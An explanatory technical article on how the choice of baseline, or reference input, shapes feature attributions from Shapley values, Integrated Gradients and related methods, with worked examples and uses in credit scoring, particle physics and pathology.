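# Baseline values for masked inputs in feature attribution

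## What a baseline value is and why attribution methods need one

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes a fixed list of features (also called input variables), such as the columns of a table, the patches of an image or the words of a sentence, and returns a number, such as a credit score or the probability that a photograph shows a dog. An attribution method divides that number among the features, giving each one an attribution, which is a positive or negative score for how much it contributed to the prediction. For a loan applicant, the attributions might be +20 points for income and −35 for existing debt.

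Saying that debt lowered the applicant's score by 35 points compares the applicant with someone else, or with another version of the same applicant, who has less debt or none. The baseline provides that comparison by supplying a value, or a whole input, to stand in for the features a method treats as absent. Some authors call it a reference value. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) trace the need for a baseline to the way people ordinarily assign blame. When people blame a cause, they have in mind, if only vaguely, how things would have gone without it.

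### Absence in a game and in a model

Much of the arithmetic of attribution comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should share what its members earn together. A cooperative game assigns a value to every possible group of players. In a firm with three employees, for example, one of these values is what the firm earns when a particular employee stays home. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that absence is clearly defined in a game but much harder to define in a model.

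A model is a function with a fixed number of arguments. Most models need every feature to make a prediction, so removing one takes more than withholding it, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) observe in *Explaining by Removing*. Another value has to take its place, and the model processes that value as it would any other input. Zero can look neutral and still be a poor choice. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model with blood sugar among its features. A blood sugar of zero describes a fatal condition, not a missing measurement, and a model that has correctly learned the danger of low blood sugar will treat the zero as a sign of that danger.

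One way to avoid stand-in values is to train a separate model for every subset of the features, and Covert and colleagues list several methods that do this. But the number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so 20 features require more than a million models, and the predictions come from those models instead of the one being explained. Another way is to put gaps into the training data from the start, so that the model learns to treat a particular value as "missing". For a finished model that expects a complete input, attribution methods usually fill the gaps with stand-in values.

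### Explanation by removal

Covert and colleagues found the same procedure, hiding features and measuring what happens to the model, in 26 published methods. Three choices specify each of them:

1. how the method removes features;
2. which behaviour of the model it measures, for example the prediction for one input or the error over a whole dataset;
3. how it condenses the measurements into a short summary, since there are far too many subsets to report one by one.

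Four well-known methods show how the choices combine.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour measured | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set to zero | One prediction | Change when one feature goes |
| LIME, for images | Set to a default such as grey | One prediction | Coefficients of a simple additive model |
| KernelSHAP | Average over values drawn from the data | One prediction | Shapley value |
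| Permutation test | Average over values drawn from the data | Error over a dataset | Change when one feature goes |

The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining them. The baseline is part of the first choice and is easy to overlook because methods usually take their names from the third.

The framework also counts hidden features as removed only if changing their true values leaves the output for a subset unchanged. A fixed baseline passes this test because it overwrites those values completely. Blurring part of an image fails because the blurred patch still contains information about the original pixels.

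### The value function and the Shapley value

The first two choices together produce a value function, $v(S)$. When the behaviour of interest is a single prediction, $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ count as present. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input and $x'$ for a single baseline. Then

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\; x'_{\text{rest}}).$$

The features in $S$ keep their true values, all the others take their values from the baseline $x'$, and the model runs on this masked input. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that this takes only one model run per set, but that the result is highly sensitive to $x'$, and that tabular data rarely offer a neutral value.

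A very small model is enough to show how this works:

$$f(a,b) = 2a + b + ab.$$

At the input $(3,2)$ the three terms are 6, 2 and 6, so the prediction is 14. Because of the product term, the effect of $a$ depends on the value of $b$, which makes attribution difficult. We use $(0,0)$ as the baseline. Each of the two features can be kept or masked, which gives four masked inputs.

| Features present | Masked input | $v(S)$ |
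|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $a$ | (3, 0) | 6 |
| $b$ | (0, 2) | 2 |
| both | (3, 2) | 14 |

How much of the 14 we credit to $a$ depends on the order in which the features arrive. If $a$ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 6, adding 6. If $b$ is already there, $a$ raises the output from 2 to 14, adding 12. Nothing in the model favours one order over the other. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages over all possible orders. This gives $(6+12)/2 = 9$ for $a$ and $(2+8)/2 = 5$ for $b$, which adds 2 when it comes first and 8 when it comes second.

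With $n$ features, and $N$ for the set of all of them, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the features already in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

The usual argument for the Shapley value is a theorem that it is the only rule whose scores add up to the total, treat interchangeable players alike, give nothing to a player who never changes the value, and add up when two games are added together. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that this proves less about models than people tend to assume, because the theorem takes the value function $v$ as given and a model does not come with one. Different ways of representing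 absent features yield different value functions, each with its own unique Shapley value, and the results can differ widely, so the theorem does not help in choosing a baseline.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's own method, Integrated Gradients, applies to models that have gradients, as neural networks do. The gradient with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes. Reading it off at the input alone can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example whose output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature would get no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 accounts for the entire output. Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

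$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The integral is the average gradient with respect to feature $i$ along the path from the baseline ($\alpha = 0$) to the input ($\alpha = 1$). The factor in front is the difference between the feature's input value and its baseline value.

For the running model, the line from $(0,0)$ to $(3,2)$ consists of the points $(3\alpha, 2\alpha)$. On this line, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $2+b = 2+2\alpha$, which averages 3. Multiplying this average by the distance of 3 gives 9. The gradient with respect to $b$ is $1+a = 1+3\alpha$, which averages 2.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 5. The two results again equal the Shapley values.

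The four masked inputs are the corners of a rectangle. The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over two paths along the edges from the baseline to the input, one through $(3,0)$ and the other through $(0,2)$. Integrated Gradients integrates the gradient along the diagonal from the baseline to the input. The two methods agree here because the model is linear in each feature when the other is fixed, and for any such function both methods split a product equally among its factors.

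Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give different answers for other functions. For the smaller of two numbers, with a zero baseline and the input $(1,3)$, Sundararajan and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first feature, because that feature is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value assigns one half to each feature, because the output stays at 0 if either feature is left at its baseline. They call a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective". For the cube of a sum, $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$, Sundararajan and Najmi get 180 and 36 from Integrated Gradients, which are exactly proportional to the inputs, and Shapley values of 170 and 46.

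Shapley methods and Integrated Gradients also differ in how much computation they need. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which have too many orderings to evaluate, so Shapley methods have to sample them. Integrated Gradients replaces its integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, and Sundararajan and colleagues usually found 20 to 300 points sufficient. With 20 points, their formula gives 9.15 and 5.15 on the running model, both slightly too high.

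### Completeness

That small error is easy to catch, because the exact scores must obey a sum rule, completeness:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

The attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. In the running model, $9+5 = 14-0$, whereas the 20-point approximation adds up to 14.3. This rule is called completeness, and *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) also lists the names "efficiency", from game theory, and "summation to delta".

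Shapley values sum to $v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none})$ because adding the features one at a time, in any order, takes the value from $v(\text{none})$ to $v(\text{all})$, so the changes along the way sum to the difference. Sarpong and Commey (2026) give a short proof of the same property for Integrated Gradients in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, the output depends only on the position $\alpha$. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the sum, over all features, of the gradient for each feature times that feature's total change from $x'$ to $x$. Integrating the rate of change from 0 to 1 gives $f(x)-f(x')$, and integrating the sum term by term gives the sum of the attributions.

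When the baseline prediction is zero, as it is here, the attributions add up to the prediction itself, so the baseline is easy to overlook. But of the four values in the table above, all except the 14 depend on it.

### Baselines in other methods

Sarpong and Commey hold that every additive attribution method, meaning one whose scores should sum to a total, needs a reference point, whether explicit or implicit. DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje's *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), has an explicit one. The user picks a reference input and runs the network on it, recording every neuron's activation. The method then passes contributions backward through the network in proportion to how much each neuron's activation on the real input differs from its reference activation. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 for inputs up to 10, and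 the excess above 10 for larger inputs, will output 1 at an input of 11. With a reference input of 0, DeepLIFT credits the input with that 1.

A simpler method, gradient × input, multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. It assigns 11 to the same neuron's input, so the neuron's built-in threshold must contribute −10 for the contributions to sum to the output. Shrikumar and colleagues show that this method has an implicit baseline of all zeros, because it is a first-order estimate of how much the output changes between that baseline and the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backward through a network layer by layer. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that it reduces to gradient × input for networks built from piecewise linear units, so it has the same implicit baseline in those networks.

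Occlusion hides one feature at a time, usually by replacing it with zeros or a grey patch. In the running model with a zero baseline, hiding $a$ lowers the output from 14 to 2 and hiding $b$ lowers it to 6, so the scores are 12 and 8. They add up to 20 rather than 14 because hiding either feature removes the product term, so its 6 points are counted in both scores. Gradient × input also gives 12 and 8 here because it amounts to Integrated Gradients with a single step, taken at the input.

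LIME's baseline is harder to see. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes an input by a string of ones and zeros, one for each part a person would recognise, such as a word or a patch of similar pixels. LIME switches parts off at random, records the model's predictions, and fits a linear formula to them, giving more weight to versions close to the original. To get each prediction, LIME has to turn the zeros back into something the model can process, which for images is a greyed-out patch. This stand-in value is the baseline, but it doesn't appear in the formula, which contains only ones and zeros. On the running model, a linear fit to the four masked inputs with equal weights gives slopes of 9 and 5. As the weight on the fully masked input shrinks toward zero, the slopes approach occlusion's 12 and 8.

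The plain gradient has no baseline and measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Ancona and colleagues use a formula for future capital, $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment matters far more to someone deciding where to put the next unit of money. But explaining where the capital came from requires a comparison with a baseline, such as investing nothing. If the investor has put 1,000 into the first investment and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 relative to that baseline and the second contributes 100.

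### Inputs the model has never met

The model in the running example is a formula, so its value at $(3,0)$ is as trustworthy as its value at $(3,2)$. Training, however, shapes a model's behaviour on inputs like the training examples and constrains it only loosely elsewhere. A trained model's output may therefore be arbitrary on an out-of-distribution input, which is one unlike those examples.

Masking easily produces unrealistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey consider data in which two features always have equal values. The masked inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ never occur in reality, but Shapley values with a zero baseline use the model's output at both. Sundararajan and Najmi note that with a black baseline for images, the Shapley calculation mixes black pixels with pixels of the photograph, while Integrated Gradients produces the same photograph at different intensities, which is arguably less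 strange. Sundararajan and colleagues only speculate that unrealistic mixtures distort attributions, but the worry is reasonable, because if the output falls when part of a photograph turns black, the model may have lost information it was using or may be reacting to the black shape.

*OperatorSHAP* (2026) lists two separate effects of a baseline on an attribution. The baseline changes the reference point of the comparison, and it also changes how the model behaves during the comparison. The first effect is part of what attribution means. The second is a nuisance, and checking a sum rule does not reveal it, because completeness holds exactly even when some of the masked inputs are nonsense.

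### What completeness leaves open

Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions. In the running model, the path along the edges through $(3,0)$ gives 6 to $a$ and 8 to $b$, the path through $(0,2)$ gives 12 to $a$ and 2 to $b$, and the diagonal gives 9 to $a$ and 5 to $b$. All three pairs add up to 14. That total depends on the baseline. If the baseline were $(1,1)$ instead of $(0,0)$, its prediction would be 4 and the attributions would add up to only 10.

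Two baselines can produce different attributions even when the total to explain is the same. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the product $x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, where the output is 1. With the baseline $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of one half. With the baseline $(1,0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1. The output is zero at both baselines, so both sets of scores sum to 1 and satisfy completeness. The first set explains the difference from an input where both features are zero, while the second explains the difference from an input where $x_1$ is already 1 and only $x_2$ is zero. Both are correct, but a reader who saw only the scores could not tell which baseline was used. *OperatorSHAP* therefore advises researchers to report the baseline with the attribution.

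## Choosing a single baseline

The effect of the baseline is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results: $f(x) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i$. Changing feature $i$ from its baseline value $x'_i$ to its true value $x_i$ moves the output by $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, whatever values the other features have. The order in which features arrive therefore makes no difference to the Shapley value, and the gradient that Integrated Gradients averages is $w_i$ everywhere. Both methods give

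$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i).$$

The weight comes from the model and $x_i$ from the input, but the analyst chooses the baseline $x'_i$. Moving the baseline past $x_i$ reverses the sign of the score. In the previous section's example, the investor's capital was $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with $x_1 = 1{,}000$ and $x_2 = 10$. Relative to investing nothing, the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1,050 and 100. Relative to another investor who put in 900 and 20, they are 105 and −100.

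In the running model, $f(a,b) = 2a + b + ab$, the product makes each score depend on the other feature's baseline as well. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, work out the general formula for two features with a product term. At the input $(3,2)$ with a baseline $(a',b')$, it becomes

$$\phi_a = (3-a')\left(2+\frac{2+b'}{2}\right), \qquad \phi_b = (2-b')\left(1+\frac{3+a'}{2}\right).$$

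The first bracket is the feature's distance from its baseline. The second is the slope of the output when the other feature is halfway between its baseline and true values. The three baselines give quite different explanations of the same prediction of 14.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Total to explain | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| (2, 2) | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
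| (4, 1) | 13 | 1 | −3.5 | 4.5 |

With a baseline of zero, $a$ is the larger contributor. With a baseline of $(4,1)$, its contribution is negative, because 3 is less than 4 and the output rises with $a$. The arithmetic is correct in every row, so the choice between these baselines has to depend on what the reader wants to compare the input with.

### Why a feature at its baseline value scores zero

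In the middle row, $b$ scores zero because masking it replaces a 2 with a 2, not because the model ignores it. It therefore contributes nothing, whatever order the features are added in, and in Integrated Gradients its factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. The value of $b$ still affects the score for $a$, since it sets the slope for $a$ at 4, compared with an average of 3 along the path from $(0,0)$.

A baseline value causes problems when it is itself informative. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* extends its blood-sugar example to a patient whose reading really is 0. A model might correctly predict extreme risk, but with an all-zero baseline that reading would get a score of 0. Similarly, with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients does not highlight the black parts of a killer whale in a photograph. With a baseline of any other colour, it misses the parts of the object that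 have that colour.

Ancona and colleagues say the difficulty arises because a baseline must be a valid input, so a real value equal to the baseline looks the same as a placeholder for a missing one. This is a serious problem for tables of yes/no features. In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) point out that if 1 codes presence and 0 codes absence, a zero baseline gives every absent item a score of zero. If a lender's model rejects someone for having no record of a repaid loan, the attributions cannot show that missing record as a reason.

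The inventors of Integrated Gradients accepted this property, which is close to the purpose of a baseline, since a method should not highlight missing features. One attempted fix is to choose the baseline farthest from the input within the valid range. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.3 gets a baseline of 1 and a pixel at 0.8 gets a baseline of 0, so every pixel differs from its baseline by at least 0.5. But this baseline is a crude negative of the photograph, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* observes that it contains a lot of information about the original, so the scores no longer compare the image with a lack of information. Blurred and random images are other candidates, which the section on images covers.

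### Zeros and averages

The usual baseline sets every feature to zero. Scores then explain the output by comparison with that all-zero input, which makes sense when zero means "none", as with money invested or light in a pixel. Ancona and colleagues call the choice reasonable, although arbitrary, and give another reason for it. If a network has no additive constants and each of its units turns zero into zero, an all-zero input produces an output of exactly zero for every class. Real networks do have such constants, but the output is often near zero anyway.

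Zero does not represent absence when it is just a point on a scale. Sundararajan and Najmi hold that an attribution should not change when someone records the same temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both meet this condition if the analyst converts the baseline along with the input. An analyst who uses 0 as the baseline on both scales compares the input with the freezing point of water in Celsius, but with about −18 °C in Fahrenheit.

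Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, list problems with an all-zero baseline in particle physics, where a classifier receives measurements of a collision. Some of the measurements can never be zero. A rotation angle runs from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, so zero is a direction that carries as much information as any other. A collision with every measurement at zero does not correspond to anything physical, so physicists have little to compare the real collision to.

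Many analysts first standardise their features by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Each feature's mean is then zero, so an all-zero baseline is the same as the mean baseline. Its scores describe what sets an input apart from the average one, which is a natural question to ask about tabular data. A feature close to its average gets a score close to zero. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, consider this right because an ordinary value does little to explain an unusual prediction.

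The mean may not describe anything that exists. The average of a yes/no column, for example, is a fraction. Higgs and colleagues warn that in weather and climate data, which have very many variables, the mean state often never occurs, and a model trained on realistic states may respond oddly to it. In their test case, the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection with three variables, standardising still improves on raw zeros, because the system never visits the all-zero state in its original coordinates. Using medians instead of means keeps each value within the ordinary range, but the combination of medians may still not match any person in the table.

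A mean baseline also depends on the mix of classes in the dataset. Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) found in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* that, for microscope slides of tissue, the dataset mean was stable but tended to favour the most common class. If most slides contain tumours, the mean already includes part of the tumour signal that the analyst wants to explain, and the attributions leave that part out.

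### An input with a neutral output

Izzo and colleagues define the neutrality value as the output at which the decision made with the model changes, such as a probability of 0.5 for a two-class classifier. Their baseline is an input that produces this output, so the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the threshold. A positive total means that the features together raised the prediction above the threshold, and each score is one feature's contribution to that difference.

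Neutrality alone does not pick out a baseline, however. Suppose someone acts on the running model whenever its output exceeds 10. The input $(3,2)$ is then 4 points over the threshold. The baselines $(2,2)$, $(5,0)$ and $(0,10)$ all have an output of exactly 10, and so does every other point on a curve through them. The formulas above give these scores:

| Neutral baseline | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
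|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | −6 | 10 |
| (0, 10) | 24 | −20 |

Each pair adds up to 4, and a reader could conclude almost anything about which feature was responsible.

Izzo and colleagues choose among the neutral inputs by requiring all features to sit at equivalent percentiles of their own distributions. Features that raise the output sit at percentile $p$, and features that lower it sit at percentile $1-p$. The output is therefore lowest at $p=0$ and highest at $p=1$. If it changes continuously in between, it must pass through the neutrality value, so the search starts at $p=0$ and increases $p$ until the output reaches that value. In the running model, if $a$ and $b$ are both spread evenly between 0 and 4, the baseline at $p=0.5$ is $(2,2)$ and the output is 10.

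This works for a network with a single layer, and for any other model where each feature always pushes the output in the same direction. In an ordinary network with several layers, a feature can raise the output for some inputs and lower it for others. For such networks, Izzo and colleagues treat every neuron as its own small network and repeat the search backward from the output. This produces a collection of baselines, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. They did not extend the method to regression, where the output is a quantity and there may be no threshold.

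One study compared its neutral baseline with zeros, means, the most distant observation and random draws from the data, using 100 synthetic datasets and a table of 29,351 credit card clients. As features were masked, only the neutral baseline moved the model's output steadily toward a value that favors neither class. This is partly by construction, because masking every feature leaves the neutral baseline itself. A more independent test is to replace each example's highest-scoring features with averages, retrain the model and measure the drop in accuracy. On this test, the neutral baseline did best on the credit data, but random draws did best on the synthetic data. The case for a neutral baseline therefore rests mainly on what the scores mean for a decision, and less on any clear advantage in finding the important features.

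### Whether the baseline has to be neutral

The original advice for Integrated Gradients also refers to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's score at the baseline is near zero, so that the attributions add up to the prediction. They add that this is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. With that image as the baseline, the attributions for a photograph of an elephant would include traces of the microscope and of the alteration. They therefore also want the baseline to convey "a complete absence of signal", as a black image does for object recognition. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still follows this convention, defining a baseline as an uninformative input with a near-zero score.

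In a model with two classes, a near-zero score differs from a neutral output. If a model predicts the probability that a borrower will default, an output near zero describes an excellent borrower, whereas Izzo and colleagues would look for a borderline one. With 1,000 image classes the difference largely disappears, because a neutral output gives each class a probability of about 0.001, which is also near zero.

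Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject any condition on the output and call the near-zero rule a mistake. Their main example is DETR, a network that detects objects in a picture and returns a box and a class score for each. An all-black picture still produces boxes and scores. A box coordinate of zero is just the corner of the picture, and finding an input that makes all the outputs zero at once is nearly impossible. In their view, the rule seemed to work only because early applications were classifiers, whose final step, the softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities and pushes all but the largest toward zero. They would choose the baseline from the input alone, normally an all-black image, and run the model on it to get the baseline output. The attributions then explain the difference between that output and the output for the actual input.

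In regression, several baselines can be sensible without any of them being neutral. Higgs and colleagues describe a network, built by Mamalakis and colleagues, that predicts the global mean temperature from a map of temperatures over one year. With a baseline of zero everywhere, the attributions explain why the prediction is 15.4 °C and not 0 °C, and they spread broadly over the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880, they explain why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial climate, and they concentrate over land and the mid-latitude oceans. With the map for 2025, they explain a difference of only 0.3 °C and are all small.

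Cui and Fan show that a neutral output is not always available and that attribution does not need one, but they do not show that neutrality has no value. When a threshold decides what happens to someone, that person usually wants the distance to the threshold explained. The baseline $(4,1)$ in the running model satisfies Cui and Fan's principle, but it explains only the last point of a prediction of 14. Their measure of quality cannot settle the choice of baseline. They judge attributions by how closely the scores add up to the difference in outputs, and Integrated Gradients passes that test from every baseline, up to numerical error.

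Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, instead define the reference entirely by the output, as the prediction that gives every class the same probability, which they take to represent having no evidence. Their method starts at the real input and changes it in small steps, so that the model's predictions move toward equal probabilities along the shortest route, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions. It adds up the gradients along the way. The target probability per class is 0.5 with two classes, as in Izzo and colleagues' experiments, and 0.001 with 1,000 classes, which is near zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

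The user no longer has to specify a baseline, but the method still uses one, the altered input at which the steps stop. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the original input and at this baseline. A separate check is needed to confirm that the prediction there is uniform. Many inputs can produce a uniform prediction, just as many points in the running model have an output of 10, so the rules for taking steps determine which one the method reaches. Martino and Tschiatschek penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels to keep the route smooth. The warning about the doctored microscope still applies, because an image can produce a uniform prediction while containing a lot of signal.

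### A typical member of a contrasting class

The useful comparison is often with a specific alternative, and a baseline from the contrasting class provides a realistic example of it. For example, a physicist wants to know what makes a collision look like a new particle rather than the ordinary processes that produce similar debris, and a pathologist wants to know what makes a slide look like a tumour rather than healthy tissue.

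Bardhan and colleagues simulated about a million collisions and trained a small network to distinguish those containing pairs of a hypothetical heavy quark from those produced by ten known background processes. They first considered using a single background collision as the baseline. But one collision may resemble the input in an important feature. For example, if its total transverse momentum (the summed sideways momentum of its particles) is unusually high, that feature will get a low score even though high values are typical of the heavy quark. They therefore averaged the attributions over about 200 background collisions, a technique the next section covers.

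To compare this with an all-zero baseline, they ranked the features by attribution and retrained the network on only the top few. The background ranking gave better accuracy until the list reached about 15 features. The top of the all-zero ranking did not include the lepton's momentum or the missing energy, although physicists expect both to be high for the heavy quark. However, the experiment changed two things at once, because the all-zero baseline was a single input and the background baseline was an average. Even with the background baseline, when each background process counted equally, the masses of certain jets still ranked among the top five, although they barely separate the two kinds of collision.

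Vu and colleagues applied the same idea to cancer slides. A slide is too large for a network to process whole, so software cuts it into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. A list of zeros may have an unintended meaning here, and patches drawn at random may themselves contain tumour. They take the baseline patches for a tumour slide from slides without a tumour. They report clearer heatmaps for their own method and for standard Integrated Gradients. Their numerical tests begin with patches from non-tumour slides and gradually add the highest-scoring patches of the tumour slide, so the tests use the same contrast as the baseline. The tests suit the question of what distinguishes a tumour from healthy tissue, but they don't show that the baseline would be better for other questions.

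A contrasting baseline leaves out whatever the two classes share. If the model relies on a staining pattern that appears equally in healthy and cancerous slides, that pattern will score near zero. The scores also depend on which class is chosen, because the features that distinguish a tumour from healthy tissue would differ from those that distinguish it from another kind of cancer.

### The applicant behind a credit refusal

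The choice of comparison has legal consequences when a lender turns someone down. US law requires the lender to give the principal reasons, which *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes as a list of at most four, such as insufficient income for the amount requested or length of employment. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the reasons from a credit scoring system must relate only to factors that the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. But the official interpretation does not require any particular method of selecting the reasons.

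Nair and colleagues, who work at the bank Wells Fargo, explain a refusal by choosing a reference applicant whom the model would accept and dividing the difference in predicted risk among the features. They describe several ways to choose this applicant:

- Lenders commonly set every feature at or near its best value. Nair and colleagues think the median would arguably be more reasonable.
- The nearest acceptable point to the refused applicant shows the smallest changes that would have led to approval. But the model's boundary is itself an estimate, and the reference differs from one applicant to the next, which makes it harder to explain to many customers.
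- A further option is the nearest acceptable point that differs only in features the applicant can readily change.

When the baseline is a perfect applicant, the leading reason under the linear formula is the feature with the largest weighted gap from its best value, even if most approved applicants have nearly the same gap.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) shows how the stated reason for a credit score can change with the reference. Its simulated applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue payment) and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had only just passed, delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. The second comparison used passing applicants with more similar histories of late payment, who used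 27% of their revolving credit on average, and revolving credit became the leading factor. The model and the applicant's record were the same both times, but delinquency contributed less in the second comparison because the applicant's payment history differed less from the reference group's.

Both comparisons are with people who actually passed. Sudjianto and Burakov note that the official interpretations mention two possible comparison groups, people who met or narrowly beat the passing score and everyone who applied. A lender could therefore give either reason without misreporting the model. The reason given matters to the applicant because paying down a credit card can take less time than waiting for a missed payment to disappear from the record.

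Using a real applicant as the baseline does not guarantee realistic masked inputs, because masking mixes two people's records. Credit utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so combining one person's utilisation with another's balance and limit produces an impossible record. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by treating balance, limit and utilisation as one feature and replacing them together.

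### Keeping fixed what a person cannot change

Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that, for people who want to know what they could do differently, the baseline should match them on the features they cannot change. A refused applicant can finish high school but cannot become younger. If the baseline has the applicant's age, age scores zero and the whole difference in the model's output is attributed to features the applicant can change. In the running model, the baseline $(2,2)$ keeps $b$ at its true value of 2, so the score of 4 for $a$ is the full effect of raising $a$ from 2 to 3 when $b$ is 2.

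A feature that matches the baseline scores zero, which was a fault in the blood-sugar example but is useful here. However, a reader who doesn't know the baseline may take a zero for age as evidence that the model ignores age, when the model could be penalising it heavily. An auditor looking for discrimination needs a baseline that differs from the applicant in exactly the features that this one holds fixed. Using this baseline for a refusal notice could also hide a reason that the lender has to disclose. For example, the lender must disclose a short credit history if it was a principal reason for the refusal, even though the applicant cannot quickly lengthen it.

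### Choosing the method separately

Choosing a baseline still leaves the choice of method, because Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can disagree from the same baseline. They did in the earlier example of $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at the input $(5,1)$, where the baseline is zero and the total to explain is 216. For Integrated Gradients, both features have an average gradient of 36 along the straight line from zero. Multiplying this by their distances from zero, 5 and 1, gives attributions of 180 and 36. For the Shapley value, $x_1$ adds 125 if it comes first and 215 if it comes second, an average of 170, while $x_2$ adds 1 if it comes first and 91 if it comes second, an average of 46.

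Changing the baseline while keeping each method shows how the two choices combine:

| Baseline | Total to explain | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 216 | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |
| (1, 0) | 215 | 172 and 43 | 166 and 49 |
| (0, 1) | 215 | 215 and 0 | 215 and 0 |

In the last row, only $x_1$ differs from its baseline, so completeness requires both methods to attribute the entire change in output to $x_1$. For this function, moving the baseline of $x_2$ by 1 changes the scores more than switching methods does.

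Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two methods by dividing each feature's change into many equal steps and treating every step as a separate player. The Shapley value then averages over many staircase paths from the baseline to the input. As the steps get smaller, these paths concentrate around the straight line between the two, and for a smooth function the result approaches Integrated Gradients.

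Each method also has a uniqueness theorem. In their original paper, Sundararajan and colleagues consider methods that add up gradients along a single path, and prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines. The Shapley value has the same property but escapes the theorem because it averages over several paths. Sundararajan and Najmi later characterised both methods by lists of conditions, leaving aside some technical ones. The lists share four:

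- a feature that the model does not use scores zero;
- the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores;
- interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines score the same;
- changing the units of a feature makes no difference, as in the temperature example.

The Shapley value with a single baseline is the only method that also satisfies demand monotonicity, which requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its score. Integrated Gradients is the only one that instead satisfies proportionality, which requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the feature values. Its scores of 180 and 36 have the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, unlike the Shapley scores of 170 and 46.

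Integrated Gradients can lower a feature's score when an increase in that feature raises the output. This happens in the earlier example, where the output is the smaller of two numbers. With a zero baseline and the input $(1,3)$, the first feature gets the whole output of 1. If the first feature rises to 4, the output rises to 3, but the second feature is now smaller and gets all the credit. The first feature's score falls from 1 to 0, while its Shapley value rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

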